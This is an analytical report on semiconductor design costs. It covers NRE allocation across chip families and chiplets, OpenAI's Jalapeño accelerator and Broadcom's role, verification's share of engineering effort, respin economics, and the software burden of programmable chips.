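The figure could also mostly cover tools, since it comes from an article about the EDA market. Companies such as Nvidia spend $80,000 to $150,000 per engineer on tools each year. At that rate, Apple would spend $640 million to $1.2 billion a year, or $160 million to $300 million per chip if it designs four chips a year. This is almost the same range as SemiAnalysis's, but the number of chips is a guess, so the match may be a coincidence. The description "design costs" makes the first explanation somewhat more likely.

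Comparing the programmes' annual spending avoids this problem. Apple's labour and tools would come to $3.0 billion to $3.6 billion a year, against about $830 million for Xiaomi in 2025. Apple's programme is roughly four times as expensive, although it appears cheaper in the published figures per chip.

### A cost model for a family of chips

Companies with several chips can design a block once and use it in all of them. *Chiplet Actuary* includes a simple model of what this does to NRE. Leaving out the package, which adds two similar terms, the NRE of a family of chips is

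$$\text{NRE} = \sum_{i} K_i S_i + \sum_{j} \left(K_j S_j + C_j\right)$$

The first sum is over modules, the functional blocks the company uses to build its chips. $S_i$ is the area of module $i$, and $K_i$ is the cost per square millimetre to design and verify it. Each module is counted once, however many chips contain it.

The second sum runs over the chips. $S_j$ is the area of a whole chip, and $K_j$ is the cost per square millimetre of the work engineers must repeat for every chip, mainly physical design and verifying that the modules work together. $C_j$ is a fixed cost per chip for IP licences and a full mask set.

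In an invented example, a company designs a phone chip, a tablet chip and a car chip on the same 3nm process. All three contain the same 80 square millimetres of modules, such as processor cores and memory controllers. The phone chip has another 10 square millimetres of its own, the tablet chip 20 and the car chip 40. Designing and verifying a module costs $3 million per square millimetre, the work on each whole chip costs $1 million per square millimetre, and licences and masks cost $50 million per chip.

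The shared modules cost $240 million. The table gives the other costs in millions of dollars.

| Cost | Phone chip | Tablet chip | Car chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modules used only in this chip | 30 | 60 | 120 |
| Physical design and verification of the whole chip | 90 | 100 | 120 |
| Licences and masks | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Direct cost | 170 | 210 | 290 |

The direct costs add up to $670 million, and the shared modules bring the programme's total to $910 million. Three companies that each designed one of these chips without sharing anything would spend $1,390 million between them.

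The phone chip's cost depends on how the company divides the cost of the shared modules among its products. The next table shows four ways of allocating the $240 million, assuming the company sells 8 million phone chips, 1.5 million tablet chips and half a million car chips.

| Allocation of the shared $240M | Phone chip | Tablet chip | Car chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charged to a central research budget | 170 | 210 | 290 |
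| Equal shares | 250 | 290 | 370 |
| In proportion to units sold | 362 | 246 | 302 |
| All to the phone chip, which came first | 410 | 210 | 290 |

The phone chip's cost ranges from $170 million to $410 million, although the company spends the same amount in every row. If the company releases the phone chip while the other two are still secret, the chip may seem to have cost up to $910 million, much as happened with the O1.

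Each figure can be useful for some decision. A company that already has the phone and tablet chips should compare the car chip's expected profit with $290 million, which is all it would save by cancelling the chip. With equal shares, the chip's cost in the accounts would be $370 million, and managers might cancel a chip that was worth making. Before designing anything, the company has to ask whether the three chips together will earn back $910 million.

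Equal shares have some theoretical support from the Shapley value, a game-theory rule for dividing joint costs. The rule assigns each chip the average cost it would add across every possible order of designing the three. The cost of the shared modules falls on whichever chip is designed first, and each chip comes first in a third of the orders, so each chip's share of the $240 million is $80 million.

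The choice of allocation method matters most for a chip that sells in small numbers. Each car chip carries $740 of NRE under equal shares, compared with $580 if a central budget pays for the shared modules. For the phone chip, the lowest and highest allocations differ by only about $30 a unit.

### Applying the model to real programmes

The same method gives quite different costs for Xiaomi's O1, depending on how the spending is allocated. Assigning everything spent up to April 2025 to the O1 gives 13.5 billion yuan. Dividing the 21 billion yuan spent by August 2026 equally among the O1, T1, O3, O100 and D100 gives 4.2 billion each, or about $580 million. Between those dates, Xiaomi spent 7.5 billion yuan and finished three of the five chips, which works out to 2.5 billion, or about $350 million, per chip. This understates their full cost, since work on them had begun earlier, but it suggests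 how much cheaper another chip becomes once a company has a team and some finished blocks.

An equal division among the chips is crude. The T1 is a watch chip and, excluding its modem, surely cost less than a 3nm phone processor. The O100 is on a different node, so it can reuse the RTL of any modules it shares with the other chips, but not their layout.

The model measures design work by area, so it overstates the cost of a chip that repeats one small block many times, as Epiphany-V does. It also has no term for software or for building up a team, which was probably a large part of Xiaomi's early spending. *Chiplet Actuary* says that its cost factors depend on a team's ability as well as on the complexity of the design, so higher values of $K$ could represent a new team, but nobody outside Xiaomi has the data to estimate them.

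A company that builds its products from chiplets, small chips joined in one package, can share whole chips between products as well as modules. AMD does this with its server and desktop processors. Each chiplet needs physical design and a mask set only once, even if it goes into many products.

In the invented family, the company could turn the 80 square millimetres of shared modules into one chiplet and give each product a second, smaller chiplet for its own modules. The shared chiplet would cost $370 million: $240 million for its modules, $80 million for physical design and verification, and $50 million for licences and masks. The smaller ones would cost $90 million, $130 million and $210 million. The programme's total would fall from $910 million to $800 million, even though it would need four mask sets instead of three.

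The saving is smaller in practice, because the company also has to design the connections between chiplets and a more complicated package. *Chiplet Actuary* finds that for a single 5nm product with 800 square millimetres of modules, splitting the chip in two pays off only at about two million units. Chiplets save much more when several products share the same one. In the paper's example of three 7nm products with one, two and four copies of the same chiplet, the chip-design NRE for the largest product is nearly three-quarters lower than it would be with a single large chip.

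Sharing also makes it harder to say what any one product cost. The company in the example has to allocate $240 million of its $910 million by some accounting rule if it designs separate chips, and $370 million of $800 million, nearly half, if it uses chiplets.

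## OpenAI's Jalapeño: a small team with a design partner

Jalapeño, OpenAI's first chip, is an accelerator for inference, the running of a finished AI model to answer users' requests. OpenAI had about 40 people on its chip team in 2025, while it was designing Jalapeño. Xiaomi's chip team was more than 50 times as large. OpenAI managed with so few people partly because its design partner, Broadcom, did much of the work. Neither company seems to have published how many Broadcom engineers took part, so outsiders can only estimate the total effort.

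### The chip and the team

Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026) visited OpenAI's labs and described the chip for SemiAnalysis in *OpenAI Jalapeño*. The chip's compute die is about as large as a lithography machine can print, and TSMC makes it on N3P, an improved version of N3E. A separate chiplet has 32 SerDes lanes that connect the accelerator to other accelerators. The package also contains HBM4, a new generation of HBM that few other chips used at the time.

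The designers divided the cores and the memory into slices, so they could presumably reuse much of the layout, as Olofsson did with Epiphany-V. But each core is more complicated than is usual in an accelerator. It has a cache and can execute instructions out of order, which makes it harder to verify. OpenAI saved some work because the chip didn't have to run older software.

Reuters reported that the in-house team had about 20 people in October 2024 and 40 in February 2025. Its leader, Richard Ho, had worked on Google's TPU accelerators. TBPN Digest (2025) also put the team at about 40 in September 2025, though it may have been repeating the February figure. OpenAI doesn't seem to have published a later figure. The team has probably grown, because OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) describes a second generation of the chip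 as deep in development and a third as taking shape.

In August 2026 Jalapeño existed only as engineering samples. A second version, B0, was already in the factory, and Shan and colleagues expected it to do about 25 per cent more work per watt. If B0 needed a full new set of masks, it probably added $50 million to $100 million to the cost, based on Kundojjala and colleagues' respin prices. OpenAI planned to start using the chip in its data centres by the end of 2026, but doesn't appear to have announced a start by early December. SemiAnalysis expected production to grow gradually over 2027, with most of the chips coming at the end of that year.

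### When the nine months began

OpenAI (2026) announced in June that Jalapeño had gone from "initial design to manufacturing tape-out in just nine months", which it believes is a record for an advanced high-performance chip. The announcement's summary reads "from design to production", which is misleading because volume production was still to come.

OpenAI gives no start date. Shan and colleagues date the tape-out to November 2025, so the nine months would have begun around February 2025. Reuters reported that month that OpenAI expected to finalise the design within a few months, so much of the architecture must already have existed. The nine months therefore probably cover RTL, verification and physical design, but little of the earlier planning.

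There are two earlier dates from which one could reasonably count.

| Starting point | Approximate date | Months to tape-out |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Broadcom start working together | April 2024 or earlier | 19 or more |
| OpenAI starts hiring the team and designing | Mid-2024 | About 16 |
| "Initial design", counting back from tape-out | February 2025 | 9 |

The first date comes from Tom's Hardware, which reported in October 2025 that the companies had been working together for over 18 months. OpenAI's announcement (2025) mentions only "long-standing agreements" on developing and supplying the accelerators. Some of those early months may have been spent negotiating, so the 16 months that Shan and colleagues report are a better measure of the design work.

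Sixteen months is still quick for a new team. *Jalapeño in Nine Months*, by Futurum, an analyst firm that has technology companies as clients, says that 18 to 24 months from concept to tape-out is considered fast for a leading accelerator. Jalapeño's sixteen months is somewhat shorter. OpenAI's nine-month figure makes the gain look much larger, but it probably leaves out most of the concept stage.

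SemiAnalysis also uses a figure of nine months for the time from tape-out to the August 2026 test results. Engineers had actual chips for only the last three of those months, so the first silicon seems to have arrived around May.

### What Broadcom supplied

OpenAI says that it designed the chip from scratch, that Broadcom contributed "silicon implementation" and networking, and that the manufacturer Celestica helped with boards and racks. Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* (2026) also reports that OpenAI did the core design and Broadcom brought specific knowledge. Neither account breaks the work down by stage. Most likely, OpenAI handled the architecture and wrote the RTL for the cores, while Broadcom did the physical design and supplied the interfaces and packaging.

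A design partner typically takes over once the customer has working RTL, or sometimes a netlist. The partner's engineers do the physical design and signoff, and they already have tool licences, servers and scripts for the node, which a new team would have to buy or write.

The partner also supplies interface blocks such as SerDes and the circuits that drive HBM. Hiring the analog specialists who design these blocks makes little sense for a company with one chip, because they would have little to do after tape-out. A partner can move its specialists to the next customer's chip.

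The job also includes packaging. Jalapeño uses CoWoS, a TSMC method that places the compute die and the memory side by side on a layer of fine wiring. Someone has to design that layer and check that it carries enough current and doesn't warp. The partner also arranges access to the foundry's PDK, orders wafers, secures a share of the limited packaging capacity, and handles testing.

Futurum argues that Broadcom's decade of packaging work, much of it for Google's TPUs, made the nine months possible. Its main example is face-to-face chip stacking, which Jalapeño may not use, because Shan and colleagues describe a single compute die. The broader argument is still convincing, because OpenAI could draw on blocks and procedures that Broadcom had developed for earlier customers.

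### How the customer pays

A company that orders a custom chip usually pays its design partner a fee for the design work and a price for each finished chip. The fee covers some or all of the partner's engineering, and the customer often pays it in stages. The chip price includes the partner's profit and may also recover design costs that the fee didn't cover.

The terms between OpenAI and Broadcom aren't public. Shan and colleagues write that part of Jalapeño's cost advantage comes from paying Broadcom's margin instead of Nvidia's higher one, so Broadcom evidently earns money on each chip. It could easily afford to recover design costs that way. Futurum reports that Broadcom's AI chip revenue was $10.8 billion in one quarter of 2026, so a $200 million design would cost less than 2 per cent of that.

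How much this arrangement adds to the price of each chip depends on how many are made. According to Shan and colleagues, a system of 128 Jalapeño chips draws about 160 kilowatts, including its host computers. Their article gives OpenAI's next goal as 100 megawatts, which would need about 80,000 chips. A gigawatt would need about 800,000.

Suppose a partner spends $200 million on a design, charges the customer $80 million upfront and recovers the other $120 million through the chip price. The customer might then report an NRE of $80 million, although the design cost $200 million. The partner has to add $150 to the price of each chip if it sells 800,000, but $1,500 if it sells only 80,000, so a partner that accepts a low fee will normally want a commitment to buy many chips.

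### The $500 million estimate

The best-known cost figure for Jalapeño comes from the Reuters report of February 2025. Unnamed industry sources who knew about chip design budgets told Reuters that one version of a chip for an ambitious, large-scale programme could cost up to $500 million. The software and surrounding hardware could double that. The estimate was general and came nine months before Jalapeño's tape-out, so it is weak evidence of what OpenAI spent. OpenAI has not published a cost.

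The $500 million excludes software, so it is close in scope to hardware NRE. A "version" here must mean a new chip generation, because a respin costs far less.

IBS's latest estimate for a 3nm chip is $581 million including software. If software makes up 43 per cent of that, as in IBS's 2nm estimate, the rest is about $330 million. The sources' figure of $500 million is about 50 per cent higher, which is plausible for a very large die with HBM4 and advanced packaging, especially since it was meant as an upper figure. The gap is wider with software included, because the sources' total of up to $1 billion also covers surrounding hardware, such as boards and racks, that IBS doesn't list.

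Spread over 80,000 chips, $500 million would add $6,250 to the cost of each. Over 800,000 chips it would add $625.

### How much work the headcount leaves out

Reported team sizes suggest that OpenAI's own team put in roughly 43 person-years before tape-out. This assumes that the team grew steadily from nobody in July 2024 to 20 people in October and 40 in February 2025, then stayed at 40 until November. At $300,000 per person-year, that work would cost about $13 million. OpenAI probably pays far more, but even at $1 million per person-year, its team would account for less than a tenth of $500 million.

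Broadcom, Marvell, Alchip and GUC don't seem to publish how many engineers they assign to a customer's chip. Their total headcounts are little help, because each company works on many chips at once. One can instead compare OpenAI's effort with estimates of the total effort needed to design a chip.

| Yardstick | Person-years for the whole chip | Multiple of OpenAI's 43 |
|---|---|---|
| Innovium's average for a 16nm or 7nm switch chip | 200 | 5 |
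| Gartner's mid-range 7nm SoC | 500 | 12 |
| The $500 million estimate | About 1,150 | 27 |

The last row subtracts $40 million for masks from the estimate and divides the rest by $400,000 per person-year, which covers pay, tools and IP. The result is best read as a ceiling, because the estimate was an upper figure and would also have to cover wafers, servers and the partner's profit.

Innovium's average is probably a little low for Jalapeño, a larger chip on a newer node. Gartner's SoC has many more kinds of blocks than an accelerator, but Jalapeño's node and packaging take more work. A total of 200 to 500 person-years seems reasonable, so counting only OpenAI's chip team would understate the effort by a factor of roughly 5 to 12. If the team doubled again to 80 by tape-out, its own effort would be about 58 person-years and the factor would be 3.5 to 9.

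Some of the missing work was done outside Broadcom. OpenAI credits close cooperation with its software engineers, who probably aren't included in the reported size of the chip team, and Celestica's engineers worked on the boards and racks. The estimate also counts only work on this chip. Broadcom's engineers spent years developing the SerDes and other blocks that the company sells to several customers, and counting a fair share of those years would raise the total further.

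### What OpenAI's models did

OpenAI has made stronger claims about its models' role over time. In June 2026, it attributed the project's speed to cooperation between its hardware and software engineers, Broadcom's expertise, and the use of its models in parts of the design and optimisation. In August, it wrote that AI had enabled the team to reach tape-out in nine months by exploring possible implementations and shortening the cycles of design, measurement and verification. OpenAI did not say in either announcement how many months or engineering hours the models saved.

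The measured gains are in circuit area. In November, OpenAI published a fuller account of the changes to the chip's compute blocks. 凤凰网's *AI开始优化自己的“大脑* (2026), a Chinese news report on that account, says the team began using GPT-4o, a 2024 model, in early 2025. The model suggested changes to the arithmetic circuits at the RTL stage. One new multiplier needed about 15 per cent less standard-cell area after synthesis and produced its result in one clock cycle instead of two. An adder shrank by about as much and still took two cycles.

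OpenAI estimates that such changes reduced standard-cell area by about 13 per cent in the vector units, which work on lists of numbers, and by about 10 per cent in the matrix units, which do the large multiplications that dominate AI models. According to Shan and colleagues, OpenAI's figures at the Hot Chips conference in August were 8 per cent for the vector units and 10 per cent for the matrix units. The two vector figures may use different definitions of area, or OpenAI may have revised its estimate.

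OpenAI says that tests on the finished chip confirmed the improvements. The tests can show that the new circuits work, but the percentages compare them with earlier versions that nobody manufactured. Shan and colleagues also point out that OpenAI didn't state the voltage, temperature and manufacturing conditions behind its figures. These conditions matter because designers can make a circuit smaller if they let it run slower.

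A smaller circuit makes a chip better or cheaper to produce, but doesn't by itself make it cheaper to design. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, comes closest to claiming that the models saved labour. In Briefly's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI's tech found chip optimizations*, he says they found optimisations that would have taken human designers weeks. That would be a modest saving unless there were many such optimisations, and Brockman doesn't say how many there were.

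Ho described a broader use of AI at a forum held by the EDA company Synopsys. According to Futurum, he said his engineers start "hundreds" of agents, AI programs that carry out tasks on their own, to work overnight on verification, timing and area. The agents read logs, look for the causes of failures and adjust the design tools' settings. This could save much more labour than improving a multiplier, but Futurum doesn't say whether the team worked this way before Jalapeño's tape-out.

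Shan and colleagues take the short schedule as evidence that AI speeds up chip design. The evidence is weak, because they also credit a large budget, pragmatic decisions and a very strong team, and Broadcom's existing blocks would have saved time with or without AI. Even if AI doubled the productivity of OpenAI's whole chip team, it would have saved only another 43 person-years, or about $13 million. For AI to have cut the total cost by much, Broadcom's engineers would have needed similar gains, and OpenAI's announcements don't cover how much those engineers used AI.

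The outside evidence is better for the software. To run a new model well, Jalapeño needs kernels, small programs that carry out the model's calculations. OpenAI says its coding agent, Codex, helped the team get three additional models running at high speed within two months. For selected parts of one model, the AI-written kernels ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as those by human experts. OpenAI supplied the performance figures, but Shan and colleagues watched benchmark runs in the lab and confirmed that the models were as accurate on a mathematics test as they were on Nvidia chips. They report that throughput at some settings more than doubled in under two weeks, and that Codex wrote kernels for one model without help from OpenAI's kernel engineers.

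## How effort divides among architecture, RTL, verification, physical design and software

The savings from speeding up one stage of chip design depend on that stage's share of the work. On a large chip, verification takes about half of the hardware engineering, and writing new RTL probably takes less than a fifth. If the chip is programmable, software can take more work than all the hardware stages together. These shares are rough, partly because some published breakdowns are in months, while others are in engineers' hours or dollars.

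### The Siemens surveys

Participants in Siemens EDA's latest survey of chip teams, the *2026 Functional Verification Study*, reported that verification took roughly half of project time and that most projects were behind schedule. Of the 604 participants, 320 worked on custom chips, which Siemens calls IC/ASIC projects, and 284 worked on FPGAs, chips that customers can reconfigure after buying them. Siemens EDA has run the survey since 2007 through the Wilson Research Group, a market research firm.

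The survey also tracks first-silicon success, the share of projects whose first version is good enough for production. In Siemens EDA's *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), Harry Foster, the company's chief verification scientist, puts it at 5 per cent for custom chips, down from 14.4 per cent in 2024. Foster told Semiconductor Engineering, in *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets*, that the rate used to be around 30 per cent and had dropped to 24 per cent in the survey before the 2024 one.

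If all 320 participants answered the question, 5 per cent is only 16 projects. The margin of error would still be two or three percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the fall since 2024. A change in who took part could explain some of it.

Until 2022, Siemens recruited participants from industry lists, including members of its own training site. Since 2024 it has used a sample provider, a company that finds and screens people for surveys. Siemens EDA's *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution* therefore advises against comparing exact values from before and after the change. The 2024 and 2026 results are easier to compare, although an unusual number of people skipped certain questions in 2024. Siemens EDA's *IC/ASIC Functional Verification Trend Report* (2024) still describes a random sample from industry lists, which conflicts with the company's other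 account of how it found the 2024 participants.

Siemens sells simulators, emulators and formal tools, so it benefits if chip companies think they should spend more on verification. It also wrote the survey questions and analysed the answers. To limit bias, it kept its customer list out of the 2024 sample. But its commercial interest shows in Siemens EDA's *Why First-Silicon Success Is Getting Harder for System Companies*, where Foster discusses the 2024 result and ends by recommending a Siemens verification product.

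Foster acknowledges that the survey can't show why first-silicon success fell. A large part of the 2026 sample was processor and AI accelerator projects, which are harder to verify than most chips. Brian Bailey argues in Semiconductor Engineering's *Tape-Out Failures Are The Tip Of The Iceberg* that there are too few leading-edge designs to explain the earlier drop to 14 per cent. He suspects that AI has pushed companies of every kind to work too fast.

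A low first-silicon success rate doesn't always mean that something went wrong. Frank Schirrmeister, then at Arteris, told Semiconductor Engineering that some large chipmakers plan for as many as four respins. Such a company would miss first-silicon success even if everything went as planned.

### Half, or 60 to 70 per cent

The survey puts verification at roughly half of project time. People in the industry often say it takes 60 to 70 per cent of the work, a figure that Foster, in the post on system companies, gives as a share of engineering effort rather than time.

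The *2020 Wilson Research Group Functional Verification Study* (Foster, 2020) reports that verification took an average of 57 per cent of project time in 2014, 54 per cent in 2016, 53 per cent in 2018 and 56 per cent in 2020. A SemiWiki article on the 2022 survey overstates the share, putting it at about 70 per cent of total time since 2008.

Earlier surveys also asked how many engineers worked on each project, which makes it possible to estimate the share of effort. In 2020 the average custom-chip project had 10.3 design engineers and 11.4 verification engineers at its peak. The designers spent 47 per cent of their own time on verification. If $D$ is the number of designers, $V$ the number of verification engineers and $d$ the part of the designers' time that goes to verification, then verification's share of the two groups' combined hours is

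$$\frac{V + dD}{V + D} = \frac{11.4 + 0.47 \times 10.3}{11.4 + 10.3} \approx 0.75$$

Peak headcounts are an imperfect basis for this estimate, because verification engineers may join later than designers. If the verification team averaged half the size of the design team over the project, the share would be about 65 per cent.

These hours leave out most of the people who do the architecture and the layout. Siemens's list of participants' job titles includes hardware designers and verification engineers but no physical design engineers. If those two groups do three-quarters of all the hardware work, and architects and physical design engineers do the rest, verification takes three-quarters of that three-quarters, or 56 per cent of the total. This equals the survey's average for project time in 2020. For verification to reach 60 to 70 per cent of all hardware effort, the two groups would have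 to do 80 to 93 per cent of it, which leaves rather little for physical design at 3nm. So "about half" is the better figure for the whole hardware project, and 60 to 70 per cent is plausible for a count that covers mainly the work up to the RTL freeze.

The ratio hardly varies with chip size, at least in the range the survey covers. The table uses 2020 headcounts and assumes designers spend 47 per cent of their time on verification at every size.

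| Logic gates | Design engineers | Verification engineers | Verification's share of their hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 million | 5.1 | 4.7 | 72% |
| 1 to 80 million | 8.3 | 8.3 | 73% |
| Over 80 million | 16.3 | 17.6 | 75% |

About a third of the projects were in the smallest group, and even the largest group averaged 34 engineers. The survey therefore mostly describes projects much smaller than the accelerators and phone processors in this report, so its headcounts don't apply to them.

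The type of chip matters more. Siemens EDA's *Part 8*, a post on the 2022 survey, says that a ratio of five verification engineers to one designer is not unusual for processors, which have to run any program correctly, including programs not yet written. With that ratio, verification takes 91 per cent of the two groups' hours. Projects that mostly integrate pre-verified IP blocks spend very little of their time on verification.

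The number of verification engineers per project grew by about 6.2 per cent a year from 2007 to 2022, compared with 2.7 per cent for designers. By 2022, projects had nearly two and a half times as many verification engineers as in 2007, and one and a half times as many designers. Verification engineers did most of their catching up with designers by 2014.

### Other ways of dividing the total

Kundojjala and colleagues give a split of 65 per cent for verification, 30 per cent for implementation (synthesis and physical design) and 5 per cent for physical verification, a signoff check of the layout against the foundry's rules. The percentages appear to be shares of the schedule. In a project of 12 to 24 months, verification takes 8 to 15 months and implementation takes 4 to 7.

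A stage's share of the months can differ from its share of the labour because team sizes differ. If 100 people verify a chip for ten months and 200 people lay it out for five, both stages take 1,000 person-months, although verification takes two-thirds of the time. The split also treats the stages as sequential, but in practice they overlap.

IBS divides dollars, so the verification share in its 2nm estimate depends on whether one counts software.

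| What the breakdown divides | Verification | Other shares |
|---|---|---|
| Project time, 2026 survey | About 50% | – |
| Hours of design and verification engineers, 2020 survey | 75% | Other work by designers, 25% |
| Engineering effort, Foster's rule of thumb | 60–70% | – |
| Months of design time, SemiAnalysis | 65% | Implementation, 30%; physical verification, 5% |
| Dollars including software, IBS at 2nm | 21% | Software, 43%; everything else, 35% |
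| Dollars without software, IBS at 2nm | 37% | Everything else, 63% |

Schirrmeister averaged several sets of IBS data to make a chart that uses yet another denominator, the overall project effort. He told Semiconductor Engineering that it shows the major steps from RTL development to tape-out as percentages of that total. The timeline starts at RTL, so it leaves out the architects' earlier work. The averaging also hides differences between chips, such as whether a team bought or wrote most of its blocks.

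IBS's 37 per cent looks low beside the survey, perhaps partly because it leaves out the designers' own testing. If IBS's 2nm chip has as many designers as verification engineers, and they cost the same $154 million, moving 47 per cent of the designers' cost into verification raises it to $226 million, or 55 per cent of the $411 million that IBS allows for hardware. But spending that much on designers would leave only about $103 million for the architects, the physical design engineers, the IP and the prototypes, which is too little. The true share is probably somewhere between 37 and 55 per cent.

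The table combines these figures into a rough split of effort for the hypothetical 3nm accelerator, which took 500 person-years of hardware engineering and 300 of software. Architecture is assumed to take 5 per cent of the hardware effort and physical design 25 per cent. RTL and verification share the other 70 per cent in the survey's proportions.

| Stage | Person-years | Share of hardware effort |
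|---|---|---|
| Architecture | 25 | 5% |
| RTL | 90 | 18% |
| Verification | 260 | 52% |
| Physical design and signoff | 125 | 25% |
| Hardware total | 500 | 100% |
| Software | 300 | – |

With software included, verification takes about a third of the total effort and software takes somewhat more. The architecture and physical design shares are guesses. If physical design took 35 per cent of the hardware effort instead, verification would drop to 45 per cent and still be the largest hardware stage.

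### Architecture

Most breakdowns either leave architecture out or merge it with other work. IBS has a category for it, but the public figures for 2nm don't separate it from physical design and IP. The clearest number comes from a very small project, Epiphany-V, where Olofsson spent one of the ten months on architecture.

The architects' choices determine how much work the other teams have to do. In the hypothetical accelerator, architecture takes 25 person-years, or $7.5 million. Suppose the architects find a way to use only one type of core instead of the planned two, and the second type would have needed 15 person-years of RTL work and 45 of verification. That decision saves 60 person-years, more than twice the architecture team's total effort, before counting the layout and software for the second core.

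Late changes to the specification are expensive because designers have to rewrite finished RTL, verification engineers have to write new tests, and some of the layout may have to start again. Design errors were the leading cause of functional flaws in the 2022 survey, but Foster adds that verification engineers and managers often complain about specifications that are wrong, incomplete or still changing.

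Verification gives little protection against a bad specification, because engineers check the chip against that same document. A chip can pass every test and still have too little memory bandwidth for the models its customers want to run.

### Why verification takes so much work

A circuit that stores $n$ bits can be in $2^n$ states, and a large chip stores many millions of bits. Even a small block with 100 bits has about $10^{30}$ states. An emulator that checked a new state on every cycle at 50 MHz would need about 800 trillion years to go through them. The block can never reach many of these states in normal use, but the number it can reach is usually still far too large to test one by one.

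Random tests can therefore cover only a tiny sample of the possibilities. They find common problems quickly but can take a very long time to hit a rare coincidence. Suppose a bug appears only when four independent events happen in the same cycle, each with a chance of one in a thousand. Random tests would need $10^{12}$ cycles on average to trigger it. A simulator running at 50 kHz, a thousandth of the emulator's speed, would take 231 days to run that many cycles. A thousand servers running in parallel would finish in under six hours, but they would take 231 days if the bug required a fifth such event.

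The finished chip, running at 5 GHz, would hit the four-event bug after about 200 seconds. Within minutes, customers can therefore run into bugs that a careful team missed in months of simulation.

Companies pay for emulators because each can run $10^{12}$ cycles in under six hours. Kundojjala and colleagues report that a flagship AI chip needs 6 to 12 months of continuous emulation.

### The last tenth of coverage

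A simple model shows why the last tenth of coverage takes so long. Suppose a block has $N$ situations to cover and each random test reaches one of them, all with equal probability. The expected number of tests to reach 90 per cent is

$$N \ln 10 \approx 2.3\,N$$

and the expected number to reach all of them is about

$$N\,(\ln N + 0.58)$$

With 10,000 situations, covering the first 90 per cent takes about 23,000 tests and covering the last 10 per cent takes another 75,000. Towards the end, nearly every test repeats a situation that an earlier test covered.

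Real blocks are harder to cover because some situations are much less likely than others. For each situation the tests have missed, an engineer has to work out whether the random tests are too restricted, whether it needs its own test, or whether the block can't get into it at all. This takes some understanding of the design, so adding servers doesn't help much.

Coverage also measures only what someone thought to list. Ashish Darbari, who runs the formal verification company Axiomise, told Semiconductor Engineering that on project after project, his engineers find error cases within two or three weeks that the designers had mishandled because they ran out of time. Axiomise sells this service, so he has a reason to stress what other teams miss.

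### What formal proof can and can't do

Formal tools avoid the sampling problem. They can prove, for example, that two processor cores never have permission to write to the same memory location at once. But the work can grow exponentially with the amount of storage involved, so engineers prove properties of small blocks and replace the neighbouring blocks with simple assumptions. Someone must then check that the neighbours behave as assumed.

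A proof also covers only the properties that an engineer wrote down. Siemens EDA's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* points out that a product can still fail after the team has met its coverage goals, proved its properties and booted its software in emulation. Blocks that work separately may fail together under a real workload, perhaps when the firmware lowers the voltage just as another block recovers from an error.

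Semiconductor Engineering's *The Weather Report*, on the 2018 survey, says that advanced SoCs often contain a hundred or more IP blocks, and that 89 per cent of custom chips had at least two independent clocks. When a signal crosses from one clock to another, a register may sample it just as it changes and stay between 0 and 1 for a moment. Simulating the RTL can't show this bug, because the RTL contains no exact timing. Teams need a separate tool that checks the code for unsafe crossings, or a much slower simulation of the gates.

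Foster told Semiconductor Engineering that accelerators' complex workloads make their behaviour less predictable from one run to the next, so it is harder to specify what correct behaviour is. Engineers must also test how the repeated blocks share memory and wait for one another. Both difficulties partly offset the advantage of a repetitive layout.

### Where verification engineers' time goes

Verification engineers spend more time debugging than on any other task. Foster reports that debugging took 41 per cent of their time in the 2020 survey, compared with 24 per cent for creating tests and running simulations, 19 per cent for building the test environment and 13 per cent for planning.

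Debugging starts when a test fails. The cause may be thousands of cycles earlier and in a different block, and the fault may be in the test or the reference model rather than the design. The engineer has to trace the wrong value back to its source, usually with a designer's help. The team then has to rerun the old tests in case the fix has broken something else.

Managers find debugging hard to plan. The 2022 post notes that the time it takes varies so much between projects that the last project is a poor guide to the next. Debugging is also one of the main uses of AI in verification, though only 9 per cent of participants in 2026 had integrated AI broadly into the whole process, according to Siemens EDA's *AI in Functional Verification*.

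In the surveys, verification's average share of project time stayed between 53 and 57 per cent from 2014 to 2020, even as chips got bigger. Semiconductor Engineering likewise says that verification costs have not historically risen with the square of a chip's size, despite the common claim that they do. Teams reuse old tests along with old blocks, and since they can't test everything, they stop when the remaining risk seems acceptable.

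### What a respin costs

How much verification is worth paying for depends mostly on the cost of a respin. Besides costing $50 million to $100 million, a leading-edge respin delays the product by 6 to 12 months, according to Kundojjala and colleagues. They call checking the design before buying the masks the best investment in the project.

A simple calculation supports this. Suppose the company with the invented accelerator adds 20 verification engineers for the last six months before tape-out, which is 10 person-years, or $3 million. If a respin costs $60 million, the extra engineers are worth their cost if they reduce the chance of one by at least 5 percentage points. Avoiding the delay from a respin adds to the benefit. In Kundojjala and colleagues' example, reaching the market six months earlier is worth more than $100 million for a $200 million product.

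More verification is harder to justify if it delays tape-out. The hypothetical company has 300 hardware engineers by that stage, who cost $7.5 million a month. Waiting three months costs $22.5 million and delays the product. To justify the engineering cost alone, the wait would have to cut the chance of a $60 million respin by nearly 40 percentage points. Finished chips also run tests far faster than any emulator, although engineers can see much less of what is happening inside them.

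A rich company in a hurry may therefore do better to tape out early and plan for a second version. Taping out early also gets working samples to its software engineers sooner. A start-up that can afford only one mask set can't take that risk, so it has a stronger reason to keep verifying or to simplify the design.

Foster reports that logic and functional errors were still a major cause of respins in 2026, but that participants also named firmware, power, timing, clocking, safety and security as causes.

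### When software outweighs the hardware

In IBS's 2nm estimate, the software budget pays for about 1,050 person-years. The other $411 million includes about $40 million for masks, which leaves $371 million for hardware work. That pays for about 930 person-years at $400,000 each, including tools and IP. By this measure, IBS's estimate implies more work on software than on all the hardware.

A programmable chip needs several layers of software. Firmware starts the chip and manages its power, drivers connect it to the operating system, and a compiler translates programs into its instructions. An AI accelerator also needs kernels for the calculations that models use. If customers need 200 operations in four number formats, engineers have to write 800 kernels, which takes more than 30 person-years at two weeks each. They then have to tune the kernels for different model sizes and add more when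 researchers invent new kinds of model.

Software work continues after the hardware is finished. Nick Ilyadis of Achronix called it "that gift that keeps giving" when he listed the costs of a chip for Semiconductor Engineering. The hypothetical accelerator needs 500 person-years of hardware work and 300 of software work before it is ready to sell, so software accounts for 38 per cent of the effort at launch. If 100 engineers then support the software for five more years, its share over the chip's whole life rises to 800 person-years out of 1,300, or 62 per cent.

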